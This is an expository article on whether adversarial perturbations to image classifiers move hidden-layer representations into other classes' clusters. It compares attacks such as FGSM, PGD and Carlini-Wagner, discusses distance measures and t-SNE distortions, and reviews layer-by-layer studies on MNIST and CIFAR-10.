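# Whether adversarial perturbations move internal representations across class boundaries

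## Perturbed inputs, hidden layers and two meanings of a class boundary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The usual example is a picture. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first observed that a network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change too slight for a person to notice. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

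An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same kind end up with similar lists. Researchers often say that an adversarial perturbation pushes a picture out of its own group, over a boundary and into another group. A successful attack crosses a boundary by definition, but the picture may not join another group, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

### Layers, representations and readouts

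A neural network classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a list of learned constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and together they form the input's representation at that layer. A representation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, starts out as 3,072 numbers. The network trained on these images in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) has 256 units in its last hidden layer, so each picture's representation there is a point in 256 dimensions.

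A network can be split after any layer into two parts. The first maps an input x to its representation h, and the second, called the readout, maps h to an output. Investigators choose where to split the network, and the most popular choice is after the penultimate layer, the last hidden one, because the readout from there is simple. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) describes a network in this form, as a feature map followed by one linear classifier. For each class, the final layer has a weight vector w and a bias b, and the class's score is w·h + b, the weighted sum of the activations plus the bias. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

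Most classifiers then pass the scores, also called logits, through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Carlini and Wagner count softmax as a layer, so they call the logits the "second-to-last layer", which is one step after the penultimate layer as the term is used here.

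### Norms, budgets and three attacks

An adversarial attack adds a perturbation δ to an input x, giving the perturbed input x′ = x + δ. The true class is the class x belongs to, and the false class is the one the attack pushes it toward. The attacker chooses the false class in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong class in an untargeted one.

Researchers mostly define a "small" perturbation using one of three norms, which measure the size of a vector. The L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. An attacker's budget, usually written ε, is an upper limit on one of these norms. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, generalize this by specifying a set of allowed perturbations for each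 input and letting the attacker choose the worst one.

For CIFAR-10, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the customary budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2 in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. On a colour scale of 0 to 255, the L∞ budget lets each value change by up to 8. The two budgets are far from equivalent, because changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. None of the norms tracks human perception very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that L∞ gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and an equal change across the whole image.

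Three attacks recur in the experiments:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It works out, for each pixel value, which direction of change would raise the network's loss J (a measure of how wrong its answer is), and moves every value by the full budget in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J).
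- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues argue that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone make possible, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty, and the penalty is the amount by which the best rival score exceeds the score of the false class.

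These attacks stop at different points, which affects any measurement made inside the network. In its basic setting, the Carlini-Wagner penalty falls to zero once the false class ties for the highest score. The search can then only shrink δ, so it settles near the point where the label changes. PGD keeps raising the loss until it has taken all its steps. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Pócoš and colleagues, PGD images were an average L2 distance of 1.46 from the originals, compared with 0.21 for Carlini-Wagner images, although the largest change to any single value was nearly the same (0.03 and 0.04).

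*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar contrast between two versions of one attack, an iterated FGSM much like PGD. One version stopped at the first misclassification, and the other continued well past it. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 0.48 for the first and 2.14 for the second, while the network's accuracy was 0.57% under both. The two versions are equally effective judged by the network's outputs, but they may leave the representation in different places.

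### The region and the cluster

The readout assigns a class to every point in the penultimate layer's space, including points that no photograph produces. The points assigned to one class make up that class's region.

The boundary between the regions of class 1 and class 2 lies where their scores tie:

(w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

This is the equation of a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). After training, the final layer's weights and biases fully determine it. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that in any linear classifier with several classes, each class's region is a convex polyhedron, which has flat faces and contains the straight line between any two of its points.

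A class cluster, by contrast, consists of the representations that natural inputs of a class produce, and the only way to find it is to run images through the network. Sometimes the cluster is very compact. Papyan, Han and Donoho, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), kept training networks after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and the penultimate representations of each class shrank toward their average. Su and colleagues confirmed that the representations of images from outside the training set do not collapse in this way.

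A picture's activations can fall in the region where the network answers "dog" and still be far from the cluster of dog pictures, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a network has just two units in its penultimate layer, and the cat score is the first activation and the dog score is the second. The boundary is the diagonal where the two activations are equal. Cat pictures gather around (6, 4) and dog pictures around (2, 12). A perturbation that moves a cat picture from (6, 4) to (5, 5.2) makes the network answer "dog", because the dog score is now 5.2 and the cat score is 5. The point has moved about 1.6 units and is still more than 7 units from the center of the dog cluster. Another perturbation that moved the same picture all the way to (2, 12) would also make the network answer "dog".

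Tanay and Griffin offer an explanation for why a linear classifier's boundary can run so close to one of the clusters. The training data constrain a flat boundary only in directions in which they vary. In a direction where they hardly vary, the boundary can tilt a long way and still classify almost everything as before. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Two boundaries whose weight vectors turn 10% and 90% of the way toward the low-variance direction disagree on only 0.2% of the data, yet the more tilted one lies very close to the data. Their analysis concerns classifiers that act on pixels. The final layer of a deep network is also a linear classifier, but it acts on representations. The same thing could happen there, but their analysis doesn't establish whether it does in a given trained network.

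A perturbation that moves an image across the boundary can also make it a genuine member of the other class. Tanay and Griffin describe images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to use only the right half. Moving a black-sided image to the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it the same distance again puts it truly in the other class.

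In real networks, some inputs fall inside a class region but away from the cluster. Pócoš and colleagues took images of random noise and adjusted them slightly until the network assigned them to a class with at least 95% confidence. The representations of these "rubbish class" images stayed apart from those of ordinary test images.

### Crossing by definition, joining by measurement

Suppose an attack changes the prediction from class 1 to class 2. Class 2 now scores higher than class 1, so the difference between the two scores has changed sign. The boundary is where that difference is zero, so the representations before and after the attack lie on opposite sides of it. The same reasoning applies to any change to an image that switches the prediction, even an accidental one.

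A changed output still means a changed class region when the network is cut at an earlier layer. The readout then includes nonlinear layers, so the boundary is generally curved, but a class region is still the set of points that the readout assigns to that class. If the cut is at the input, the space is that of the images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also define the boundary in this space as the set of points where two classes tie. They found that it is curved around CIFAR-10 test images and close to them in dozens of independent directions. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

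Saying that an attack "pushed the representation over the class boundary" means only that the attack worked if the boundary is the edge of the region the network assigns to a class, but it is an empirical claim if the boundary is between clusters of representations. An attack has output-space success when it changes the network's predicted class. It has representation-space success when, at a stated layer and by a stated measure, the perturbed input is closer to another class than to its own. This second definition is a working one, and it includes the layer and the measure because changing either can change the result.

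Feinman and colleagues described three places where a misclassified input might lie relative to the natural data. It may be over the boundary but still far from the false class, close to the false class's data but well away from the boundary, or between the two classes when both are near each other and the boundary. To catch attacks, they built a detector that uses the last hidden layer to flag inputs whose representations have little training data of the predicted class around them, such as an input the network calls a dog that has few training dogs nearby. They expected the detector to struggle when the perturbed input lies very near the false class's data.

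In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel looked up the 75 training images whose representations were nearest to the input's at each layer. They argue that an attack that also brings in neighbours from the false class is harder to detect and more likely to work on other networks.

The distinction is also useful outside classification. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026) studies perturbations that stop software from working out where a photograph was taken. The systems it targets retrieve similar pictures from a gallery, so the neighbours of the representation matter directly. Under an existing method, GeoShield, the retrieved pictures still largely resembled the original scene. Under the paper's own method, the retrieved pictures came from quite different places, even at an L∞ budget of 2/255. This comparison rests on visual inspection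 of examples, so it illustrates the question but doesn't settle it.

Pócoš and colleagues describe three ways a perturbed input's representation might behave as it passes through the network. It might move a little further from its own class at each layer. It might stay with its own class through much of the network and then jump to the false class at some hidden layer. Or it might never leave its own class, so that the error arises only at the last layer, as with the cat at (5, 5.2), whose representation is still beside the other cats when the final scores favor the false class. In their experiments, which of these happened depended on the attack.

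## How to measure distances within and between classes

Researchers have to measure how far a representation is from a class to determine which of the three routes described by Pócoš and colleagues an attack takes. They can measure this distance in several ways, two of which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same perturbed input.

### Six quantities

Let h be an input's representation at some layer, h′ the representation of its perturbed version, and d(u, v) the distance between two representations u and v. The simplest choice of d is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between u and v.

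- Displacement is d(h, h′).
- Within-class distance is an average over natural inputs of one class. For inputs with representations h₁ to hₙ, it is the sum of d(hᵢ, hⱼ) over every pair, divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.
- Between-class distance is the same average over pairs with one member from each class. For classes of n and m inputs there are n × m such pairs.
- Distance to a class mean is d(h′, μ), where μ = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n.
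- The false-class ratio takes all the perturbed inputs that the network wrongly assigns to a class, averages their distances to the natural inputs of that class, and divides by the within-class distance of that class.
- Neighbour share is t/k, where t is the number of true-class members among the k natural inputs nearest to h′.

The false-class ratio comes from *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019), which calculates it for each class and then averages over classes. A ratio of 1 means that the perturbed inputs are as far from the natural members of the false class as those members typically are from one another. A ratio below 1 means that the perturbed inputs are more central to that class than a typical member. In adversarially trained networks, Mao and colleagues measured ratios from 0.97 to 1.85.

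Pócoš and colleagues calculate the neighbour share by searching only training images of the true and false classes, so a share below one half means that most of the neighbours belong to the false class. Papernot and McDaniel search all classes, so an image surrounded by a third class would have a share of zero even though none of its neighbours would belong to the false class.

### A worked example

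Suppose the penultimate layer has two units. Class A's natural inputs produce activations of (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and class B's produce (8, 0), (8, 2), (10, 0) and (10, 2). The class means are (1, 1) and (9, 1). The readout classifies an input as A when the first activation is below 4 and as B when it is above 4. An attack moves the activations of a class A input from (1, 1) to (4.4, 1).

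The output changes to B, so the attack has output-space success. The input started at A's mean, so its displacement of 3.4 is also its distance from that mean. It is now 4.6 from B's mean. Each class has four pairs of points 2 apart and two pairs 2.83 apart, so the average within-class distance is 2.28. The perturbed point is 3.74 from B's two nearer members and 5.69 from the other two, an average of 4.71. Dividing 4.71 by 2.28 gives a false-class ratio of 2.07.

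The between-class distance is 8.13, so a typical unattacked member of A would have a ratio of 8.13/2.28, or 3.57, if measured against B in the same way. The attack has lowered the ratio a good part of the way toward 1, to 2.07, but the point is still closer to A.

The neighbour share depends on k. The two nearest natural inputs are both from A, so the share is 1 when k = 2. The next two are from B, so it falls to one half when k = 4.

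Displacement doesn't measure the direction of movement. Moving the same input from (1, 1) to (1, 4.4) also displaces it by 3.4, but the network still classifies it as "A" and the point is 8.7 from B's mean.

### Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors drawn from the origin:

1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. Measured from the origin, the perturbed point is about 13 degrees above the horizontal axis, B's mean is about 6 degrees above it, and A's mean is 45 degrees above it. The point is therefore much closer to B by cosine distance, which reverses the conclusion about the attack.

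| Measure for the point (4.4, 1) | To class A | To class B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the class mean | 3.40 | 4.60 |
| Average Euclidean distance to the class's members | 3.56 | 4.71 |
| The same average divided by within-class distance | 1.56 | 2.07 |
| Cosine distance to the class mean | 0.154 | 0.006 |

Published ratios depend on the choice of distance. Mao and colleagues use an angular distance, one minus the absolute value of the cosine, which changes the false-class ratio in the example from 2.07 to 0.76. The perturbed point would then look more typical of B than B's own members.

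Angles depend on where the origin is. If we added 100 to every first activation and moved the boundary to 104, the network's answers and the Euclidean distances would stay the same, but all the points would lie in nearly the same direction from the origin. Cosine distance is also undefined for the member of A at (0, 0), which has no direction.

When every representation has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both distances rank neighbours in the same order. But halving the Euclidean distance quarters the cosine distance, which may partly explain a result that Steinberg and Munro (2022) report in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*. They measured displacement both ways, as a fraction of the typical distance between natural inputs, and the average was lower for cosine distance at every hidden layer they examined.

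Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much natural inputs vary in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a move of 2 units is unremarkable along the first axis and extreme along the second. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the usual recipe. Subtract from each training representation the mean of its class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of what remains, pooled over all classes. The squared distance from h′ to a class mean μ is then

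(h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

In the worked example, each class has a variance of 1 along both axes and no correlation between them, so Σ is the identity matrix and Mahalanobis distance equals Euclidean distance.

The recipe assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that these clouds all have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that representations from several strong image models violate both assumptions. In SwinV2-B, the lengths of the vectors varied far more than they would in Gaussian clouds, and inputs with long vectors got large Mahalanobis distances whether or not they belonged to a known class. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing Σ made the class shapes more alike. Across 44 ImageNet models, it also made the distance consistently better at flagging images of unfamiliar things. Müller and Hein did not study attacks, but the same problem would arise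 there, because a perturbation that only lengthens the representation could look like a departure from the class.

### Comparing layers and networks

A displacement of 3 may be large at one layer and negligible at another, because layers differ in the number of activations and in their typical size. In the 18-layer network that Steinberg and Munro examined, the representation has 65,536 activations near the input and 512 near the output. If every activation changed by 0.01, the displacement would be 2.56 at the earlier layer and 0.23 at the later one.

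The usual remedy is to divide the displacement by the typical distance between natural inputs at the same layer. Steinberg and Munro use the mean over all pairs of the 9,267 test images that their network classified correctly, and calculate it separately for Euclidean and cosine distance. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) uses the median to compare networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At one attack budget, the median distance between unperturbed digits was 23.1 in networks trained against FGSM and 29.7 in networks trained against another one-step attack. A displacement of 3 would be 13% of the median distance in the first case and 10% in the second.

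In the worked example, the mean distance over all pairs is 5.62 and the median is 6.16, so the normalised displacement is 0.61 using the mean or 0.55 using the median. With ten classes of equal size, about nine in ten pairs come from different classes, so the divisor is mostly a between-class distance. A normalised displacement of 1 therefore means the input has moved about the usual distance between two classes, though not necessarily toward another class.

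The false-class ratio is already normalised, but its value depends on which natural inputs go into the divisor. After the collapse that Papyan, Han and Donoho observed, within-class distance would be tiny for training images but not for new ones, so a ratio based on the training images would be huge.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, divide the squared displacement by the number of units in the layer. This gives the average squared change per unit, which corrects for layer size but not for activation size. They then calculate how much this average grows from one layer to the next, and compare that with the growth that harmless changes to the image produce between the same layers.

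Counting neighbours avoids the scale problem because a neighbour's rank has no units. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) record the rank of the first neighbour whose class differs from the input's. For the perturbed point in the worked example, that rank is 3. They point out that ranks can be compared between spaces of different dimension but discard absolute distances. A point with a neighbour share of 1 could be in the middle of its class or far outside it.

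Pócoš and colleagues also tried a measure that keeps distances. They represent a class locally by all the weighted averages of its k members nearest to the perturbed input, and measure the distance from the input to the closest average. With k = 2 in the worked example, the closest average is (2, 1) for class A and (8, 1) for class B, at distances of 2.4 and 3.6. To compare layers, they find the weighted average of training representations that best matches the perturbed input's representation at each layer. They then apply the same weights to the training images and measure how far the blended image is from each class in pixel space. This puts all the distances in the same units, but they are measured from the blended image rather than the representation itself.

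### Random noise of equal size

Any change to an image moves its representation somewhat. Researchers therefore add random noise of the same size as the attack to the same image and repeat the measurement, to separate the effect of the attack's direction from the effect of its size. If the noise produces the same displacement, the attack's direction did not cause that displacement.

Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) ran this control in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*. They scaled random noise to the same size as FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. In the last third of a 110-layer network, the change caused by noise shrank while the change caused by the attack grew sharply, so the perturbation's size alone can't explain the attack's effect there.

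Whether random noise and an adversarial perturbation are equal in size depends on the norm. Noise drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε has the same L∞ limit as an FGSM perturbation with budget ε, but only about 58% of its Euclidean (L2) length. Matching the two in L∞ would therefore give the attack the advantage of a larger L2 perturbation.

The unperturbed image is also a necessary control. Pócoš and colleagues compared each original image with an attacked version and a noisy version, and found that the originals were already closer, on average, to the wrong class the attack later produced than to the other wrong classes. If a perturbed image is closer to "dog" than to "truck", the original may have been too, so only the change in distance to "dog" can be attributed to the attack.

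### Changing the distances without changing the network's answers

Dividing by a typical distance corrects for a layer whose activations are all ten times larger, but not for uneven stretching. Suppose two class means are at (0, 0) and (4, 3) and a perturbed input is at (3, 0). The input is 3 from the first mean and 3.16 from the second. Halving the second activation for every input and doubling the readout's weights on it leaves every score and prediction unchanged. But the second mean moves to (4, 1.5), which is only 1.80 from the input, so the input is now closer to the second class.

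A ReLU network can make this change without any extra layer. Halving the weights and bias that feed a unit halves its activation, and doubling its outgoing weights keeps the network's output the same.

More generally, for any invertible matrix D, replacing the representation h with Dh and the readout's weights W with WD⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes that Euclidean and cosine distances depend on the choice of coordinates and are not properties of the function the network computes. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and proposes a different way of measuring angles. Changing coordinates this way keeps each input on the same side of the class boundary, but may change how close it is to a class cluster.

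Cain tested how much difference this makes in trained networks. In a small CIFAR-10 network, inserting a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others left all predictions the same but changed the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity for about 37% of images. Cain inserted these matrices deliberately, so the figure does not measure how far ordinary training runs differ from one another. It also does not measure how often the new neighbour came from a different class, the kind of change that would alter a neighbour share.

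Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) reached a related result in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, using simple linear models with closed-form solutions. In some of these models the cosine similarities were not unique, and in others the penalties used to keep weights small during training determined them. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes this to training that leaves angles unconstrained. It shows that the freedom disappears if the representations must have length 1, because the only matrices that keep every such vector at length 1 are rotations and reflections, which preserve distances and angles. This supports using cosine distance for encoders trained with that constraint, but ordinary classifiers usually have no such constraint on their penultimate layer.

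Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem, because stretching the representations also changes Σ, and the two effects cancel. If both classes in the example above have a variance of 1 along each axis, halving the second activation reduces its variance to 1/4. The distance to the second mean is then √(1² + 1.5²/0.25) = √10 ≈ 3.16, as before. For the same reason, Cain recommends whitening the representations, which gives them equal variance in every direction. However, Cain's covariance matrix covers all inputs together, whereas Müller and Hein's covers variation within classes, and the closer class may differ between the two. Scaling vectors to length 1 beforehand, as Müller and Hein advise, also makes the distance depend on the coordinates again.

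### Why distances become alike in high dimension

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term for each unit. When the units vary independently, a sum of hundreds of terms usually differs from its average by only a small percentage, so most pairs of points are about equally far apart. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points from a standard Gaussian distribution. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances were around 25, and none was below 20. In 3 dimensions, the average distance is about 2.3, but the spread is nearly as wide as in 300 dimensions.

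*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that the gap between a point's nearest and farthest neighbours collapses as the dimension grows, so a little noise can change which point a similarity search returns as nearest. Some points, called hubs, may also become the nearest neighbours of many others without being close to them in any useful sense.

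High dimension also pushes the false-class ratio toward 1. Take two Gaussian classes in 300 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and means 10 units apart. A flat boundary halfway between the means would classify almost every point correctly. Yet the within-class distance is about 24.5 and the between-class distance about 26.5, so even unperturbed members of one class would have a ratio of 1.08 against the other. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that perturbed inputs have joined the false class, unless the researcher also reports the ratio for unperturbed inputs.

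Trained networks are probably less extreme than this. Their units are not independent, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that dependence slows the concentration of distances. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that real data lie near surfaces of much lower dimension than the space around them. Separate clusters also help. According to *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021), the concentration result does not apply as long as the distribution of distances has several distinct peaks, such as one for pairs within a cluster and another for pairs in different clusters. Even where distances become similar, the nearest neighbour may still be the right one. In simulations in *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the relative gap between near and far points went to zero, but under some conditions a noisy point's nearest neighbour was still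 very likely to be the correct one.

### Two-dimensional pictures

Papers on adversarial examples often include a plot that shows each representation as a dot and each class as a coloured cluster. Most of these plots are made with t-SNE or UMAP, which reduce many dimensions to two. t-SNE converts each point's distances to the others into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the dots so that the distances between them give similar probabilities.

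*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how well separated the clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. If the constant is 100, distances of 1 and 2 become about 10.05 and 10.20, so a twofold difference shrinks to 1.5%. The paper measures separation with the silhouette score, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The perturbed point in the worked example scores 0.25 as a member of A. The paper shows that for any dataset there is another with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots.

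Their result about outliers is more relevant to attacks. A perturbed input may cross the boundary and end up far from every class, but t-SNE assigns each point some neighbours, however distant, and tends to draw it beside them. In a test on 5,050 bank customers, including 50 fraudsters with unusual records, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with the other customers. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept them mostly separate. So if a t-SNE plot shows perturbed trucks among natural birds, the trucks' representations may have joined the birds or may be near neither class. UMAP has had less theoretical study, but in preliminary experiments by Bergam and colleagues it also drew much the same clusters for a real dataset and a barely separated imitation.

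Measurements made in a projection are affected by its distortions. Ismalej and colleagues calculated how often a perturbed digit's unperturbed version was among its ten nearest natural neighbours. For an undefended network under FGSM with a budget of 16/255, the figure was 87% in the original 64 dimensions of the penultimate layer, but 25% after the same representations were reduced to three dimensions with M-PHATE, another projection method.

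## Following a perturbed input from layer to layer

Only a few studies have followed the same perturbed inputs from layer to layer. Some measure how far the representation has moved from that of the original input, some measure which class it is near, and some measure whether it still resembles natural data. These measures can give different results for the same input, which explains several findings that seem to conflict.

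### How far the representation moves

Steinberg and Munro trained a ResNet-18 to 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. They attacked every test image the network classified correctly and recorded the representations at ten checkpoints. The first checkpoint is the image, the next five are among the convolutional layers, and the seventh is the penultimate layer. The last three are the ten class scores, the ten softmax probabilities computed from them, and the predicted label, written as a single 1 and nine 0s.

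Steinberg and Munro attacked the network with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. Both FGSM and BIM could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. FGSM fooled the network on 83.2% of the images, BIM on 99.7% and Carlini-Wagner on all of them. Steinberg and Munro measured only the successful attacks.

Under all three attacks, the normalised displacement mostly grew with depth, since a layer can amplify the difference it receives. It rose most smoothly under BIM. Under FGSM, it jumped between the scores and the probabilities. Carlini-Wagner changed the hidden activations least, and the displacement jumped between the probabilities and the label.

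A near-tie between two classes would produce that late jump. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", and an attack changes these to 0.49 and 0.51. The two lists of probabilities are 0.71 apart, while any two different labels are 1.41 apart, so half of the change appears only when the network turns a 51% probability into the answer "dog".

Displacement has no direction, so these curves can't show whether the images approached the false class or just moved away from where they began.

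### Which class the neighbours belong to

Pócoš and colleagues also measured direction, in three small networks. Two classified MNIST digits. One of these was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 128 units (98.0% accuracy), and the other had two convolutional layers (98.9%). The third was a deeper convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (87.2%). The researchers avoided state-of-the-art networks to keep other influences on the representations out of the experiment.

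They generated about 12,000 perturbed images per network with four attacks, each designed around a different norm:

- For L0, they wrote their own attack. It picks the pixel with the largest loss gradient, tries a range of values for it, and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the true class. It repeats this until the label changes or it has altered 50 pixels.
- For L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all values, they used the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises this sum.
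- For L2, they used Carlini-Wagner itself.
- For L∞, they used PGD with a range of budgets, up to 0.15 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Pócoš and colleagues first measured average distances at each layer, from the original, attacked and noisy versions of an image to training images of the true class, the false class and all the other classes. The attacked images came closer to the false class in the later layers, while their distance from the true class slowly rose. The original images showed no such shift. But the researchers did not think these averages could be compared between layers of different sizes.

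They therefore used the neighbour share, which they calculated at every layer for one pair of classes at a time, such as 4s that the network classifies as 9s after perturbation. They chose pairs with about 100 such images and averaged the share over those images.

In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the true class under every attack. Under PGD, almost all the neighbours came from the false class after several layers of the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, but only at the end of the convolutional MNIST network. Under the L0 attack, a narrow majority also tended to come from the false class by the end. Under the L1 and L2 attacks, the images often still had mostly true-class neighbours near the last hidden layer, even though the network misclassified every image.

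By this measure, PGD usually succeeded in both representation space and output space, while the L1 and L2 attacks often succeeded only in output space. The evidence is limited in places. Pócoš and colleagues plotted three pairs of classes per network, and the pattern differed for each pair. They also don't report the value of k, which affects the neighbour share.

An older experiment, which used much larger perturbations, found a closer match between neighbours and outputs. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, attacked a VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on MNIST. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours at a given layer, among 200 training images per class. For unperturbed images, accuracy was above 95% at all four layers tested. For images perturbed by FGSM, it was 69% at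 layer 4, 45% at layer 7, 26% at layer 10 and 23% at layer 13. Accuracy fell sooner with PGD, to 18% at layer 7 and 5% at layer 13.

The network's accuracy was 20% under FGSM and 4% under PGD, so about as many images had lost their true-class neighbours by layer 13 as were misclassified. The perturbation budget was 0.3, meaning each pixel could change by up to 30% of its full range. That is twice the largest budget Pócoš and colleagues allowed on the same digits, and it is large enough that an attack can keep changing the image well after the label has changed.

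### Projecting onto a class

Pócoš and colleagues' second method blends training images and measures the blend's distance from each class in pixels. Bečková, one of the paper's three authors, sets it out as an algorithm in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (2024).

At each layer, the algorithm takes the k training images, of any class, whose representations h₁ to hₖ are nearest to the perturbed representation h′. It then finds their best weighted average by choosing weights α₁ to αₖ that minimise

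‖α₁h₁ + … + αₖhₖ − h′‖

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. All the averages that such weights can produce make up the convex hull of the k points. For three points, the hull is the triangle between them.

Applying the same weights to the pixels of those k images produces the blend. Take a perturbed 4 that a network classifies as a 9. At an early layer, the weights in the best average might be 0.6 on one training 4 and 0.4 on another, and the blend would look like a 4. At a later layer, the weights might be 0.2 on a 4 and a total of 0.8 on two 9s, and the blend would look mostly like a 9.

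The method keeps the weights but discards the distance between h′ and the best average. If a perturbed input had moved far from all natural data, the method would still produce a blend, which might be an ordinary 9. The result can therefore show which class the input most resembles, but not that the input has joined that class.

In almost all cases, the distance to the false class fell from layer to layer, gradually in the fully connected network and mostly over the last few hidden layers in the two convolutional ones. PGD had the largest effect, as it did on the neighbour counts. Some images were still nearer to their true class at the penultimate layer even though the network misclassified them. Bečková has no explanation for these images and suggests studying them in future work.

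### Why a minimal-change attack stops at the boundary

The attacks' stopping rules probably explain many of them. Carlini-Wagner and its elastic-net variant search for the smallest change that works, so they should stop just past the point where the two classes tie, whereas PGD continues past that point.

A minimal-change attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its stopping point depends only on the readout. In the two-unit network described earlier, cats gather around (6, 4) and dogs around (2, 12), and the label changes where the two activations are equal. A cat at the center of its cluster needs to move only 1.4 units to reach that line, but at least 4.5 units to be as close to the center of the dogs as to the center of the cats. The attack would stop after 1.4 units, where the cat's nearest neighbours could still all be cats.

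The search may also be biased towards such places. The attack can try many directions and settles on one in which the label changes soon, so if the boundary runs close to the true class's cluster in some directions and far from it in others, the attack will tend to find the close ones. Bečková didn't test this account, but if it is right, true-class majorities should be common under the L1 and L2 attacks and rare under PGD, which is the pattern in the neighbour counts.

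The size of the perturbation seems to matter less than whether the attack continues after the label changes. PGD's images were much further from the originals than the Carlini-Wagner images were, which could suggest that size explains the difference. But the L0 attack, which stops as soon as the label changes, made the longest perturbations of the four attacks in Euclidean terms, in all three networks. On CIFAR-10 their average length was 2.19, compared with 1.46 for PGD, and the neighbours still ended up almost evenly divided.

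The ResNet-18 experiment also suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack stops close to the boundary. Steinberg and Munro rounded the FGSM and BIM images to the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store. They did not round the Carlini-Wagner images, because rounding would essentially have undone the attack, even though it moves each value by at most half a level. Part of the reason is that many of the attack's changes are smaller than half a level, so rounding erases them.

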